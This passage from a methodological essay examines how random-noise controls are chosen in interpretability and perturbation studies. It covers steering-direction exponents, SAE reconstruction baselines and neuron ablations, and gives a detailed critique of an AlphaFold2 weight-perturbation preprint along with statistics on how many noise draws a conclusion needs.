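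They rotate an activation by a growing angle and record the change near the end of the model. Small rotations have little effect, and the response then rises. They define the breaking angle as the point at which the response reaches half of the maximum for the less responsive of the two directions. After measuring this angle for each direction alone (α₁ and α₂), they measure it for mixtures, where φ sets the proportions, and fit the exponent p in

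(sin α·cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α·sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

If only the size of a push matters, once scaled by each direction's sensitivity, p is 2 and the breaking points form an ellipse. If p is above 2, mixtures of directions need a larger push than the ellipse predicts. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction needs alone. In the extreme case, where each direction has an independent threshold, this factor is √2, or 41% more.

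| Kind of direction | How they obtain it | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active directions in a learned dictionary | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | A search for directions that change later layers most | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3.3% |
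| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal component | The directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | Equal chance of every direction | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.5% |

These figures come from Gemma-2-9B. The first three kinds are candidates for features and the last three are controls. The results for contrastive directions held in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and also fell towards 2 with rotation. They argue that imperfect estimates of the features would produce the lower values found in language models.

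The difference is consistent but small. For contrastive directions, an even mixture needs about 6% more push, and the interval for MELBO almost reaches 2. The difference may also have another cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that the tolerance for small rotations might be a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the normal range. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone can't identify a feature.

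The exponent is a useful measure because it removes each direction's own sensitivity from the comparison. When the researchers measured the response by the change in the model's predictions, it was up to about 70 times as strong in the most responsive directions as in the least responsive ones. This made their first plan, to set one threshold for all directions from the response to random vectors, unworkable, because some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. With such a range, whether an effect counts as "more than random" can depend heavily on which random directions are chosen.

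### When the baseline changes the conclusion

The choice had already mattered in a debate about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers use it because many of the directions seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. The difference between the sum and the original activation is called the reconstruction error.

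Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, measured how much this error matters to GPT-2, an early language model. He replaced an activation with its reconstruction and recorded how much the next-token predictions changed. As a control, he replaced the same activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The reconstructions changed the predictions considerably more than the random points did. If the errors were just noise, the two changes should have been about equal, so the result suggested that the autoencoders were failing in some systematic way.

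Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated this type of comparison with random directions that match the covariance of real activations. The reconstruction errors were as harmful as before, but their effect no longer looked abnormally high against this baseline.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. For a small perturbation, the expected squared change in the output is tr(JᵀJC), where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations and C is the covariance of the noise. Suppose an activation has 768 entries, the later layers respond equally to 100 directions and not at all to the rest, and 90% of the natural variation lies in those 100. White noise has 13% of its power in those directions and covariance-matched noise has 90%, so at the same length the matched noise has about seven times the expected squared effect.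 A reconstruction error that falls mostly in the 100 directions therefore looks pathological compared with white noise but ordinary compared with matched noise.

The two baselines support different conclusions. The white-noise comparison still shows that reconstruction errors fall in directions the model is sensitive to. The covariance-matched comparison suggests that the errors are no worse than other changes in the directions where activations normally vary. But such changes can be meaningful, since they resemble the difference between one text and another, so errors that are no worse can still do harm. For judging whether an autoencoder preserves what a model needs, the amount of harm the errors cause is more informative than its ratio to the harm from either kind of noise.

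More recent results show that the stricter baseline doesn't always overturn a finding. In the table of exponents, random differences inherit the covariance of the activations and still give a p of 2.05, almost the same as white noise. The exponent is probably less sensitive to the baseline because it already excludes each direction's own sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's simpler observation is that feature directions produce a larger response than random ones. Their main example uses white noise for the random directions, so covariance could account for part of that gap.

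The same doubt applies to the introspection and judging experiments. Their vectors are differences between activations, but their random vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Adding differences between the activations for randomly paired texts, rescaled to the same length, would show whether the models respond specifically to concepts and judgements or to any realistic change. The large gap between a rise and a fall in the ratings makes it seem unlikely that this control would completely reverse the judging result. The case for introspection depends more on the missing control, because the random vectors may lie in directions that the model's detector doesn't use.

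### Matching the damage

A researcher can also choose the control by its effect rather than its size. One control in *How Far Can You Steer?* did this for steering vectors by matching the disturbance on unrelated prompts. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to neurons. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs before the nonlinear function. In many current models, a negative pre-activation produces a small negative output instead of zero. With the function SiLU, for example, the output never falls below about −0.28. Kong and colleagues asked whether models use these small values.

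The researchers selected neurons by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a neuron's distribution of pre-activations is from a Gaussian one. In each layer, they took the 1% of neurons with the largest distance and set their negative pre-activations to zero. As the first control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons, repeated over ten draws. Changing the random neurons had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen3 8B, whereas changing the selected neurons substantially raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Changing the top 2% of neurons in each layer instead of the top 1% was enough to double the perplexity of Llama and Mistral.

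The random control shows that the selected neurons are unusually important, but not that they matter specifically for grammar. Damage to any important neurons could make a model worse at grammar along with everything else. For a second control, Kong and colleagues therefore disabled neurons in order, starting with the smallest Wasserstein distances, until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took roughly 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

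They then tested grammar with two large collections of sentence pairs, each containing a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Only the change to the selected 1% of neurons caused large drops in accuracy. The perplexity-matched control left grammar largely intact, although it affected 20 to 50 times as many neurons.

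On eight tests of other abilities, such as scientific knowledge and common-sense reasoning, the order reversed. In Llama, the matched control raised the average error rate by about 11 points and the selected neurons by about 4. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where the control raised it by 2 points and the selected neurons by 5. The reversal is important because no match is perfect, and if one intervention were simply stronger, it should do more harm on both kinds of test. The Llama benchmarks used 40% of the low-distance neurons, a little more than the 35% needed to equalize perplexity. This excess can't explain why the control did less harm to grammar, but it may account for part of its greater harm on the other tests.

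Matching on perplexity also makes it possible to compare which kinds of token become harder to predict in each condition. Because tokens are nearly equally hard to predict on average in the two conditions, any that are harder in one must be offset by others that are easier. In Llama, disabling the selected neurons made determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation relatively harder to predict than the control did, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This agrees with the grammar tests but doesn't independently confirm them, because both results come from the same intervention.

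The control still differs from the intervention in other ways besides its effect on grammar. It uses neurons from the opposite extreme of the Wasserstein ranking and spreads the damage over a large part of each layer. Perhaps any small set of influential neurons would harm grammar more than a slight impairment of half the network. Adding random neurons until perplexity matches would avoid selecting from the opposite extreme, but the two sets would still differ in size. A closer test would use an equally small set of neurons chosen for their effect on perplexity but with ordinary distributions, if a model has enough of them. Kong and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and two interventions that are equally harmful there might not be equally harmful on conversation or computer code.

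## What happened when AlphaFold2's weights were perturbed?

Mehta's preprint of July 2026 is the clearest example of the two controls used together, because it applies white noise and spectrally shaped noise to the same weights at every depth of AlphaFold2. A predicted protein unfolded gradually and almost identically on repeated runs under SGC, whereas random noise of the same power often made it fall apart, though not on every draw. Mehta concludes that the gradual response depends on structure already present in the learned weights. The measurements support the narrower claim that AlphaFold2 tolerates a uniform shrinking of its weights much better than random noise of equal power.

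Mehta is an independent researcher in India and the preprint's only author. The code is available only on request, and there is no known replication or published reply. The study is large for one person with two laptop graphics cards. It comprises 59,163 runs, of which 576 are noise controls.

### The model and the perturbation

AlphaFold2 predicts the position of every heavy atom in a protein from the protein's sequence of amino acids, or residues, and an alignment of sequences from related proteins (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The alignment helps because residues that touch each other tend to mutate together during evolution.

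The first stage of the network, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks that repeatedly revise two arrays of activations. One array describes the aligned sequences. The other, called the pair representation, holds 128 numbers for every pair of residues. The structure module then turns these arrays into coordinates. It places each residue separately, so the chain can break if the arrays are badly wrong. In a process called recycling, the model feeds its prediction back in as an input and repeats the calculation. Mehta used 32 rounds of recycling, so each run produced 33 structures.

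AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy by giving each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. *AlphaFold2 Reveals Structural Patterns of Seasonal Haplotype Diversification in SARS-CoV-2 Nucleocapsid Protein* gives the usual bands, in which a score above 90 means very high confidence and one below 50 means very low confidence.

SGC blurs each weight tensor W and multiplies the result by a factor λ (W′ = λ·Gσ(W), where σ is the width of the blur). In the main setting, λ is 0.75 and σ is 0.30 of the distance between neighbouring entries. It changes every tensor in a perturbed block, including the offsets and multipliers of the normalisation layers. A run at depth d perturbs only the first d blocks, so depth 3 perturbs blocks 0, 1 and 2.

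Mehta also gave the model far fewer related sequences than usual, 64 plus 64 extra ones instead of 512 plus 5,120. Using more sequences makes the prediction less sensitive to changes in the weights. With 128 plus 128 sequences, the share of runs in which the structure was destroyed (an RMSD above 20 Å or a pLDDT below 30) fell from 3.0% to 0.2%. Mehta did not test the default setting and lists this as a limitation.

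### A gradual unfolding

The noise controls all used ubiquitin, a small and very stable protein of 76 residues. Mehta calculated the RMSD between the predicted and crystal structures using one carbon atom per residue. Without perturbation, it was 0.72 Å.

| Number of blocks perturbed | RMSD, counting from the first block (Å) | RMSD, counting back from the last block (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.2 | 0.78 |
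| 20 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 3.89 | 1.81 |
| 35 | 19.60 | 2.15 |
| 48 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

From depth 4 to depth 20, the prediction's RMSD from the crystal structure stayed between 0.65 and 0.85 Å. It reached 1.36 Å at depth 25, peaked at 23.0 Å at depth 34, and was between 3 and 5 Å from depth 44 onwards. Mehta suggests that part of the harm comes from a mismatch between shrunken and normal blocks, which disappears when nearly all the blocks are shrunken.

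Three seeds gave almost the same curve except at depths 1 and 3, differing by about 0.1 Å at depths 5 to 20. At depth 3, the structure collapsed on every seed. At depth 1, one seed gave 3.49 Å while the other two stayed near 0.7 Å, so SGC can also produce a failure that depends on the seed.

The difference between the table's two columns shows that the early blocks matter more than the late ones. Mehta takes it as evidence against generic damage, because damage that depended only on the number of blocks would give matching columns. But noise might also do more harm in the early blocks than in the late ones, and Mehta tested noise only from the first block onwards, so the difference can't distinguish SGC from noise.

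The response is also very sensitive to λ. With σ at 0.30, the highest RMSD at any depth beyond 5 was 1.5 Å for λ = 0.80, 6.1 Å for 0.77 and 33.5 Å for 0.73. The main setting lies within this narrow range.

### Noise of the same power

Mehta ran each kind of noise at all 48 depths with three seeds. The two white-noise draws at depth 5 mentioned earlier gave RMSDs of 0.8 Å and 14.0 Å. At depth 10, noise of the same power gave very different results.

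| Perturbation at depth 10 | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | Intact, 0.6 to 0.7 Å | Intact, 0.6 to 0.7 Å | Intact, 0.6 to 0.7 Å |
| White noise | Shattered, 10 to 58 broken bonds | Intact, 0.9 to 1.2 Å | Unfolded, about 23 Å, at most one stretched bond |
| Spectrally shaped noise | Intact, 0.7 to 0.8 Å | Shattered, 46 to 59 broken bonds | Intact, 0.7 to 0.8 Å |

A bond counts as broken here if two neighbouring residues are more than 5 Å apart, compared with about 3.8 Å in a real protein. Ubiquitin has 75 such bonds. Across all depths except 3, white noise broke the chain in 80% of runs and SGC in 18%. The severity differed even more. The chains broken by white noise had a median of 25 broken bonds, and the median of their largest gaps was 36.5 Å. Of the 25 chains broken by SGC, 23 were at depths between 27 and 39 and had a single bond stretched to between 5 and 7 Å.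 The other two were at depth 1.

The effect of spectrally shaped noise depended on the seed. Seed 43 gave broken chains from depth 3 onwards, with up to 71 of the 75 bonds broken. With the other two seeds, the structure stayed close to the crystal structure until depth 28 and then unfolded to an RMSD of 12 to 16 Å, with the chain still connected. The results under SGC were fairly similar, though the transition was smoother. The protein stayed folded until a depth in the twenties and then unfolded in one piece. According to the preprint's abstract, the controls "confirm that random corruption of equal magnitude produces debris, not conformations". This fits most of the white-noise runs but not two of the three runs with spectrally shaped noise.

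The 144 white-noise runs are also closer to three draws, each extended 48 times, than to 144 separate trials. Mehta's pseudocode seeds the random generator, then draws noise for each block in order. If each run restarts the generator in this way, the noise at depth 10 is the noise at depth 9 plus noise for one more block. A draw that ruins an early block will then usually ruin all the deeper runs as well, which would explain why seed 43 never recovered.

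A new seed also changes more in the noise runs than under SGC. In both, it changes which related sequences the model receives, but in the noise runs it also changes the noise, while SGC has no random part. Mehta therefore repeated one direction three times under SGC but tried three directions under noise, and this design explains some of the difference in reproducibility. Keeping one noise draw fixed while varying the sequences would make the comparison fairer, and a fixed draw might be as reproducible as SGC.

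### Confident predictions of broken proteins

White noise also made pLDDT unreliable. Some white-noise runs had a pLDDT of 91, in the "very high confidence" band, although their chains were broken and their RMSD was above 15 Å. Under SGC, pLDDT fell as RMSD rose, so it remained a reasonable guide to accuracy.

Mehta explains that the part of the network that computes pLDDT keeps its trained weights, but noise in the Evoformer gives it activations unlike any it received in training. Mehta therefore judges the runs by RMSD and intact bonds. A researcher who judged them by pLDDT would have counted some of the worst failures as successes, and might have concluded that AlphaFold2 withstands white noise fairly well.

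### Half and double the power

The supplement also reports results for white noise at half and double the matched power. Half-power noise did little structural damage before about depth 20, close to the depth where SGC begins to do harm. At matched and double power, damage appeared much earlier and varied greatly between seeds.

The strength of the perturbation clearly matters as well as the random draw, since halving the power delayed the damage by roughly 15 blocks. Mehta, however, writes that the outcome depends on the draw and not on the strength, stressing that results differed far more between seeds than between doses.

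White noise with half the power has 71% of the length. If it starts to do harm at about the same depth as SGC, then SGC is gentler than white noise by a factor of only about 1.4 in length. This estimate is rough because it uses only the depth at which damage begins, not how severe it is. Still, the gap is small compared with those other researchers have found between random and chosen directions, although comparing SGC and white noise at only one power made it look like a difference in kind.

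Random changes to these weights can also be useful with other amounts of noise. Mehta cites an earlier method, AlphaFold-RandomWalk, that adds structured random noise to the Evoformer's weights and produces protein conformations good enough to use as starting points for physical simulations.

### Distance in the pair representation

Mehta also looked for differences inside the network, recording the pair representation after every block in every recycling round for nine SGC conditions and both kinds of noise. Mehta reduced each pair of residues to one number, the length of its 128-entry vector on a compressed scale, and kept only pairs at least six positions apart in the chain, which left 4,970 values per snapshot. Mehta then subtracted the average of the nine SGC conditions at the same seed, round and block to remove whatever they had in common.

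Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, then showed that 97.0% of the remaining variance among the SGC snapshots lay along a single axis, with the conditions ordered along it roughly by strength. To see whether noise moved the model in the same way, Mehta measured each snapshot's distance from the ten-dimensional subspace that best fitted the SGC data.

| | SGC | Spectrally shaped noise | White noise |
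|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the SGC subspace | 1.3 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Standard deviation between seeds along the main axis | 0.02 to 0.27 | 7.7 | 23.0 |

Mehta infers that the changes in structure under SGC do not result from generic network failure. The distances support this only weakly, because the subspace was fitted to the SGC snapshots, so almost any other kind of perturbation, random or structured, would lie farther from it.

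The single axis is also less surprising given that all the conditions except the unperturbed model and blur alone shrink the weights, and differ mainly in how much they shrink them or in how many blocks. Blur alone stayed very close to the unperturbed model, and pure scaling was very close to full SGC. A more informative test would leave one SGC condition out of the fit and measure its distance from that fit, then do the same for a structured perturbation that doesn't shrink the weights.

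### The collapse at depth 3

At most depths, SGC did less harm than matched noise, which indicates that AlphaFold2 tolerates SGC's direction. Depth 3 was an exception. When Mehta shrank blocks 0, 1 and 2, the predicted chain broke apart on all three seeds, with 43 to 66 broken bonds, while each kind of noise caused a collapse on only one seed in three. Perturbing block 3 as well brought the prediction back to normal.

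The collapse occurred with all five of AlphaFold2's published sets of weights, with a mean RMSD between 16.1 and 18.7 Å, and with all three sizes of alignment. It also occurred at a λ of 0.80, where SGC has only about two-thirds of the power it has at the main setting. This consistency makes the collapse the study's best candidate for a specific fragility.

The noise runs used only one of the five sets of weights, however, so the one-in-three figure may not hold for the others. Mehta describes the five sets as separately trained from different random starting values, but if some of them shared an early stage of training, their agreement would be weaker evidence. All five sets also ran in OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. Repeating depth 3 in the original code would show whether the result depends on the reimplementation.

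Mehta calls the collapse the "block-2 anomaly" and concludes that block 2 is sensitive to coherent shrinking rather than to random damage. But the depth-3 runs always change blocks 0 and 1 along with block 2. Mehta also suggests that shrinking the first three blocks may shift the activations into a state that block 3, still at full strength, can't process. The problem would then be the boundary between shrunken and normal blocks, and block 2 may not be fragile. Shrinking block 2 alone, or only blocks 1 and 2, would help separate the two explanations, but Mehta leaves such tests to later work.

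### Shrinking weights and turning them

Mehta splits the SGC perturbation into a scaling part, (λ − 1)W, and a blurring part, λ(Gσ(W) − W). Over the whole Evoformer, the scaling part has a norm of 526.44 and the blurring part has a norm of 34.74. Scaling therefore makes up 99.57% of the power, measured by squared norm. Most of the blurring part also points along the weights, and the component that points in a new direction has a norm of only 16.81.

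The scaling part is a quarter of the weights, so the weights have a norm of about 2,106. SGC shortens them to about 1,549 and adds 16.81 at right angles, which turns them by about 0.6°. Matched white noise, with a norm of about 557, turns them by about 15° and slightly lengthens them. The experiment therefore mostly compares shrinking the weights with turning them. Normalisation layers cancel much of the effect of shrinking but not of turning, so SGC should produce a milder response even if the weights held no information about how proteins unfold.

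Mehta similarly thinks the effect depends on how the perturbation aligns with the weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes every product in the network predictably, while noise disturbs each one independently. Mehta adds that the controls don't prove this is the only mechanism, and that a smooth failure mode or an artefact of the architecture could also explain the results. The data are compatible with all three explanations because the study tested no other perturbation of the same power that was aligned with the weights.

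Near the point where the protein begins to unfold, Mehta considers the blur's effect out of proportion to its power. With λ at 0.77, adding the blur raised the peak RMSD from 4.6 to 6.1 Å and extended the disruption from 14 depths to 18. Mehta attributes this to the small component in a new direction but has no satisfactory explanation of how it works.

The larger component of the blur may explain it more simply. Averaging a weight with its neighbours also shrinks it, so the blur in SGC adds to the shrinkage from scaling. On Mehta's norms, SGC with a λ of 0.75 multiplies the weights by an effective factor of about 0.736 and has roughly 12% more power than scaling alone by 0.75. The separate percentages for the two parts don't reflect this because they leave out the product of the parts. Similarly, blurring at a λ of 0.77 corresponds to scaling alone by about 0.755. Mehta reports elsewhere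 that lowering λ by one step of 0.01 moves the onset of disruption by 2 to 5 blocks, and that the blur shifts the boundary by no more than one such step.

One of Mehta's other results fits this explanation. Two groups of contacts in ubiquitin break at the same depth under pure scaling by 0.75. They stop breaking together, at least temporarily, when Mehta adds the blur, but also under pure scaling at a λ of 0.74 or below. Comparing the blur at 0.77 with pure scaling at 0.75 and 0.76, rather than at 0.77, would test the explanation directly. The existing runs include pure scaling from 0.70 to 0.85 in steps of 0.01.

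### Blurring weights in a shuffled order

Mehta also tested whether the blur's effect depends on the order of the weights, by shuffling the entries of each tensor along every axis, applying the blur, and restoring the original order. This averaged each weight with random partners instead of its neighbours. At a σ of 0.30, shuffling made no difference. At a σ of 0.50, with λ at 1 and all 48 blocks perturbed, the ordinary blur gave an RMSD of 2.45 Å and a pLDDT of 70.1, while the shuffled blur gave 1.84 Å and 82.7.

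Mehta concludes that the local arrangement of the weights carries information. This partly answers the objection that their order is arbitrary, because if it were, the two blurs should do equal harm on average. But the results appear to come from single runs, and they might differ as much between one shuffle and another as they did between the two blurs. Mehta also describes the two blurs as having identical power, which shuffling doesn't guarantee. If neighbouring weights resemble each other, averaging a weight with its neighbours changes it less than averaging it with randomly chosen weights. The ordinary blur would then have done more harm with less power, which would strengthen Mehta's conclusion.

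The shuffled blur can also be compared with the white noise, although Mehta doesn't do this. At a σ of 0.50, the blur gives each entry's own value a weight of about 0.79 along each axis, or 0.62 in a matrix. If the randomly chosen entries it mixes in are unrelated, the blur shrinks the matrix to about 0.64 of its length and turns it by about 15°, roughly the same angle as matched white noise. Yet ubiquitin's predicted structure stayed within 2 Å of the crystal structure with all 48 blocks perturbed.

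Turning the weight matrices by 15° may therefore not be enough to break up the predicted structure. One possible reason is that the blur also shrinks the matrices, which reduces the error that each block adds to the running total. Another is that the blur hardly changes a vector whose entries are nearly equal, such as the multipliers of a normalisation layer, while white noise gives every entry its own random error. Much of the damage from white noise could therefore come from a few vectors. This is an inference from the size of the kernel, and nobody has tested it.

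### The lowest frequencies

Vectors with nearly equal entries also matter for spectrally shaped noise, because they have almost all their power at zero frequency. Mehta's supplement describes the zero-frequency term as negligible, but it also reports that 73.8% of the weights' power is in the lowest frequency band, from 0 to 0.01 cycles per entry. That band covers 2% of the frequency range, so a flat spectrum would have about 2% of its power there. Since SGC subtracts roughly a quarter of each weight, its perturbation has nearly the same spectrum as the weights.

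Both statements could be true, but of different tensors. The band analysis averages the power of 160 spectra without normalizing them, so the largest values dominate. A vector of 128 multipliers near 1 has a power of about 128² = 16,384 at zero frequency, while a matrix 128 entries wide, with unrelated weights of about 0.1, has an average power of about 1.3 at each frequency. A few such vectors could therefore produce the 73.8% even if the zero-frequency term is negligible in every matrix. The band also includes the lowest nonzero frequencies of long tensors, so the figure doesn't measure the zero-frequency term alone.

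If the multipliers are the cause, the control perturbs them very mildly. As in the earlier example of the constant vector, the perturbation stays constant and loses half its power on average. It multiplies the whole vector by one factor between 0.75 and 1.25, which resembles SGC more than noise.

This might explain why two of the three draws of spectrally shaped noise left the protein intact until depth 28, whereas white noise usually did more harm. If so, the difference between the two controls comes from how they treat a few vectors, not from the spectrum. This inference is also untested, but a rerun with white noise in the nearly constant vectors could check it.

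### Controls that would separate the explanations

Other perturbations with the same power could show which property of SGC makes the response gradual. For simplicity, the controls in this table start from pure scaling by 0.75 instead of full SGC.

| Control | What stays the same as in scaling by 0.75 | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by 1.25 | Power, and the direction of the weights | Whether the weights have to shrink |
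| Multiply each tensor by 0.75 or 1.25 at random | Power, and the direction of each tensor | Whether all tensors have to change together |
| Multiply each weight by 0.75 or 1.25 at random | Power, and the size of every change | Whether it is enough for large weights to change most |
| Add white noise to the matrices and scale everything else by 0.75 | Power in each tensor, and the change to all vectors | Whether noise in the vectors causes the damage |

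The simplest of these tests is to multiply the weights by 1.25. A gradual and reproducible response would support Mehta's view that alignment with the weights is what matters. If the predicted structure broke apart instead, the result would have more to do with weakening the blocks than with alignment. Either outcome seems possible, because scaling both sets of attention weights by 1.25 multiplies the attention scores by 1.56, which can make the model attend too narrowly.

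Scaling each tensor by its own random factor would also solve the problem with the seeds, because the control would have a random part but keep the pattern inside every tensor. If some draws left the protein folded and others shattered it, as happened with noise, then the reproducibility of SGC would come from changing all the tensors by the same factor, and the weights' internal structure would not be enough to explain it. Some variation between draws is likely, because the random factors would multiply the scores in attention layers by 0.56, 0.94 or 1.56, depending on the draw.

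To test whether the direction of the blur matters, a researcher could scale the weights by 0.736 and add random noise with a norm of 16.81, distributed over the tensors in the same way as the blur's perpendicular component. If the result matched SGC, the direction would not matter. The test would be most informative near the onset of unfolding, where Mehta found that the blur makes a difference.

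None of these controls would take much computing time. A run on ubiquitin takes about 10.5 seconds on the faster of Mehta's two laptop graphics cards, so 100 draws of one control at one depth would take about 20 minutes.

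## How many random draws and seeds does a conclusion need?

Each of Mehta's noise controls uses three draws, which is too few for most conclusions about random noise, no matter how many times the model runs with them. A conclusion needs enough independent repeats of whatever it generalises about, such as many noise draws for a claim about noise of a given power, or many trained models for a claim about an architecture.

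### What a seed can change

Two runs of a test can differ for several reasons. A new noise draw changes the perturbation. Sampling at inference can change, for example, which related sequences AlphaFold2 receives or which of several likely words a language model picks. New test items (images, prompts or proteins) change what the model is tested on. A new training run produces different weights, because training starts from random values and usually takes the data in random order. Each of these can have its own seed, so a paper that reports "three seeds" needs to specify what they control.

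Hardware can add small differences between runs even when every seed is fixed. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a method for selecting answers to questions, reports training the same configuration twice on the same file and seeing the average score change by 0.0010. Scores from three training files with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. One rerun can't measure the hardware effect precisely, but the comparison suggests that most of the variation came from the seed.

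In Mehta's tests, a new seed changes the noise as well as the alignment sample in the controls, so their spread doesn't measure the same thing as the spread under SGC. The existing runs can't separate the two causes, because one seed number sets both and each noise draw met only one alignment sample. For white noise at depth 10, the runs fill three cells of a grid with nine:

| | Alignment sample 42 | Alignment sample 43 | Alignment sample 44 |
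|---|---|---|---|
| Noise draw 42 | Shattered | Not run | Not run |
| Noise draw 43 | Not run | Intact | Not run |
| Noise draw 44 | Not run | Not run | Unfolded |

A crossed design tests every noise draw with every alignment sample. If each noise draw had the same outcome with every alignment sample, the draw would determine the damage, whereas if each alignment sample had the same outcome with every draw, the sample would determine it. A mixed pattern would mean that some noise is harmful only with some alignment samples. SGC left the structure intact with all three alignment samples at this depth, so the samples alone probably don't cause the damage, but they could matter more in a model that noise has already damaged.

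Crossing noise draws with alignment samples also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between them. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the damage between noise draws and σ_a the standard deviation between alignment samples. If the two effects simply add, the average over m draws crossed with k samples has a standard error of √(σ_d²/m + σ_a²/k). Suppose σ_d is 10 Å and σ_a is 1 Å. With 300 runs, three draws crossed with 100 alignment samples give a standard error of 5.8 Å, while 100 draws crossed with three samples give 1.2 Å.

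The same applies to test items. Zou and colleagues' 180,000 trials per model, for example, use 600 random directions and 30 prompts. A researcher can instead give every item its own noise draw, which estimates average accuracy efficiently. But if the model then fails on an item, the researcher can't tell whether the item is fragile or the draw was unusually harmful.

### What three draws can show

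The structured change is a single perturbation, so the simplest test ranks it among the noise draws. Suppose it is no different from a random draw. It is then equally likely to take any place when the researcher orders all m + 1 perturbations by the harm they do. If b of the m noise draws do at least as much harm as the structured change, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With three draws, p can't go below 1/4, even if the structured change does far more harm than every draw. With 19 draws, p can be as low as 0.05, and with 99 it can be as low as 0.01. When the test is whether the structured change is milder than noise, b is the number of draws that do no more harm than the change does. At depth 10, all three white-noise draws did more harm than SGC, so b is 0 and p is 0.25.

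With 19 noise draws, p reaches 0.05 only if every draw does less harm than the structured change. Suppose 2% of all possible noise draws do at least as much harm as the structured change. About 32% of studies with 19 draws would include at least one of these, which raises p to 0.10 or more. With 99 draws, p stays at or below 0.05 even if up to four of them do this much harm, and only about 5% of studies would have more than four.

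Theiler and colleagues measure how many standard deviations a result lies from the average draw. This avoids the limit of 0.25 but requires an assumption about the distribution. If damage is Gaussian, a result must lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean of three draws to reach a one-sided p of 0.05. Damage is clearly not Gaussian when some draws destroy a protein and others leave it intact.

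Counting failures needs no such assumption, but three runs still leave a wide confidence interval for the failure rate. If each run has a 1/3 chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in three runs is (2/3)³, or 30%. If all three runs fail, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the failure rate is 37%, the rate r at which r³ = 0.05.

| Independent runs | Chance of missing a failure with probability 1/3 | If no run fails, the failure rate is below | If every run fails, the failure rate is above |
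|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 63% | 37% |
| 8 | 4% | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | Almost 0 | 5% | 95% |

At depth 3, the structure collapsed in three of three runs under SGC and in one of three under each kind of noise. For SGC and one kind of noise, Fisher's exact test takes the total of four collapses in six runs as given and calculates how often three of them would fall under SGC by chance. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and four of these contain only collapses, so the one-sided p is 4/20 = 0.2. If the structure kept collapsing in a third of the noise runs and in all three SGC runs, Mehta would need about 36 noise draws to bring p just below 0.05.

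Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the three SGC runs use different alignment samples but the same perturbation. Testing whether this perturbation does more harm than random ones means comparing one structured change with three random draws, one of which also caused a collapse. The Monte Carlo p-value is then (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

Agreement across AlphaFold2's five sets of weights strengthens the evidence that the structured perturbation causes collapse. If the five count as independent, five collapses out of five raise the lower bound on its failure rate from 37% to 55%. But Mehta ran the noise controls on only one set. The failure rate under noise at depth 3 is still estimated from one collapse in three draws, with a two-sided 95% interval from about 1% to 91%, and more SGC runs can't narrow that interval. Three white-noise draws at depth 3 in each of the other four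 models would have taken only 12 more runs. If SGC had then done more harm than all three draws in every model, the probability of that happening by chance would have been (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001, again assuming independent models.

### Runs that share a noise draw

Mehta's 144 white-noise runs at the matched power appear to share three draws, and the half-power and double-power runs probably reuse them. In the pseudocode, the dose changes only the standard deviation of the noise, so if each run restarts the generator, a given seed produces the same noise pattern at every dose, scaled up or down. Reusing the patterns would make the comparison between doses fairer, but all 432 white-noise runs would then use only three patterns.

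Runs that share a draw tend to fail together. If each draw has k runs and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n runs estimate the average as precisely as n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs would. Excluding depth 3, Mehta has 141 white-noise runs, 47 per draw, and 80% of them had broken chains. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that percentage would be 3.4 points. Mehta doesn't report a correlation, but if it were 0.9, the 141 runs would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 22 points.

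A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole clusters, where a cluster is one noise draw with every run that used it:

1. Pick as many draws as the study has, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep all the depths, items and alignment samples that belong to each chosen draw.
3. Recalculate the result.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If the study tests every item with the same set of draws, the researcher resamples the draws and the items independently. But resampling can't make up for having too few draws. Three draws allow only ten different resamples, and a resample has a one in nine chance of being a single draw repeated three times. The method needs at least a few dozen draws to be reliable.

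### When outcomes split in two

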